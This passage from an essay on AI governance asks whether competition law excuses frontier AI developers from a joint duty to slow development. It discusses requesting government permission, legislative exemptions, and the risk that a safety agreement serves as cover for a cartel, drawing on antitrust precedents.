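In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which antitrust experts answered a question about such cooperation. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would work well for testing and incident reports, where firms mostly need to know which details to leave out. It would help less with an agreement on the pace of development, because the agreement itself may be illegal.

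### Whether a legal bar ends the duty

If competition law forbids developers to agree on a slower pace, their duty to obey just laws may count against a joint duty to make such an agreement. Competition law protects customers from powerful companies, and Rawls's natural duty of justice gives the companies a reason to respect it even when they think a particular rule is mistaken. The principle that "ought" implies "can" is a weaker objection, because firms are able to sign an illegal agreement.

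But the law blocks only one way of slowing down. Each developer can still delay its own training, and developers can jointly ask for a law that would slow them all. In 1961, in a dispute between railways and lorry companies, the Supreme Court ruled that competition law doesn't stop businesses from campaigning together for legislation, even if they hope it will hurt a competitor.

If the law bars developers from agreeing on a slower pace, their joint duty to agree becomes a duty to seek permission. Suppose two landowners have a duty to clear a blocked stream before it floods a village, and then learn that it runs through a nature reserve where nobody may dig without a permit. They shouldn't dig without one, but they must apply for it and warn the villagers in the meantime. A single developer can request permission, so even Collins, who rejects joint duties, could accept that each firm has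 a separate duty to do so.

The request also tests whether a firm stands ready, as Aas requires. If a developer blames competition law for its speed but has never asked for permission, its excuse is no better than that of a landowner who never applied for the permit.

Firms can get some forms of permission quickly. In the spring of 2020, when American hospitals were short of masks and gowns, the Justice Department promised to answer requests about joint work on the pandemic within seven days. That April it told five medical suppliers that it didn't intend to challenge their cooperation with the government to find and distribute protective equipment. The suppliers were not allowed to use the arrangement to raise prices or reduce supply.

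A letter like this states only what the department plans to do. It wouldn't have stopped ChatGPT subscribers from suing, so an agreement on pace might need an act of Congress. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff put forward a bill in July with a narrow exemption for developers that share information about threats. The exemption could help developers pool reports, but not agree to slow down. Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies work together under an exemption, and Trump rejected the September calls for regulation.

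If the government refuses permission, the developers are excused from making the agreement while the refusal lasts. They still have to do whatever they lawfully can, including sharing incident reports and delaying any model that is too dangerous to train. They should also ask again when circumstances change, for example after another serious breach or an election.

### Safety as a cover for a cartel

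Others share Hawley's suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading firm has more to gain than its rivals from an agreement that preserves their relative positions.

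The two-firm example leaves out everyone except the firms, so it can't distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. The firms might gain 4 each from slowing down because they avoid a disaster, or because they can keep selling old models at full price. Suppose a slowdown costs 100 million customers $5 each in delayed improvements, or $500 million in all. If it lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, it saves the public $1 billion on average and is worth having. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, it saves $100 million and customers lose overall. Nobody knows the true figures, and the developers profit if people accept the higher estimate of the risk reduction.

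Companies have used safety as an excuse for limiting competition before. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and the engineers could not overrule it. A decade later the court held that steel companies could be liable for how they had tried to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of a widely used safety code. They had recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the pipes.

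The engineers' case suggests that if AI developers privately agreed on a pace of development, a court would not let them defend the agreement by arguing that competition in AI is itself too dangerous, even if they were right. That argument belongs before a legislature, which can also hear from customers and smaller rivals. Amodei's November proposals partly reflect this view, since they would give the government the power to block dangerous training and releases under a defined procedure.

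Hanley and Rao's suspicion is therefore a good reason to deny developers a broad exemption that lets them set the terms themselves, but a weaker reason to refuse a narrow one. Congress could approve a delay of fixed length, require evaluators to report how each firm used the time, and forbid the firms to raise prices or discuss customers during the delay. Firms that wanted the time for safety work could accept those terms, much as the medical suppliers accepted limits on their cooperation in 2020. If the developers lobbied for the delay but against the ban on raising prices, Congress would have good reason to reject both requests.
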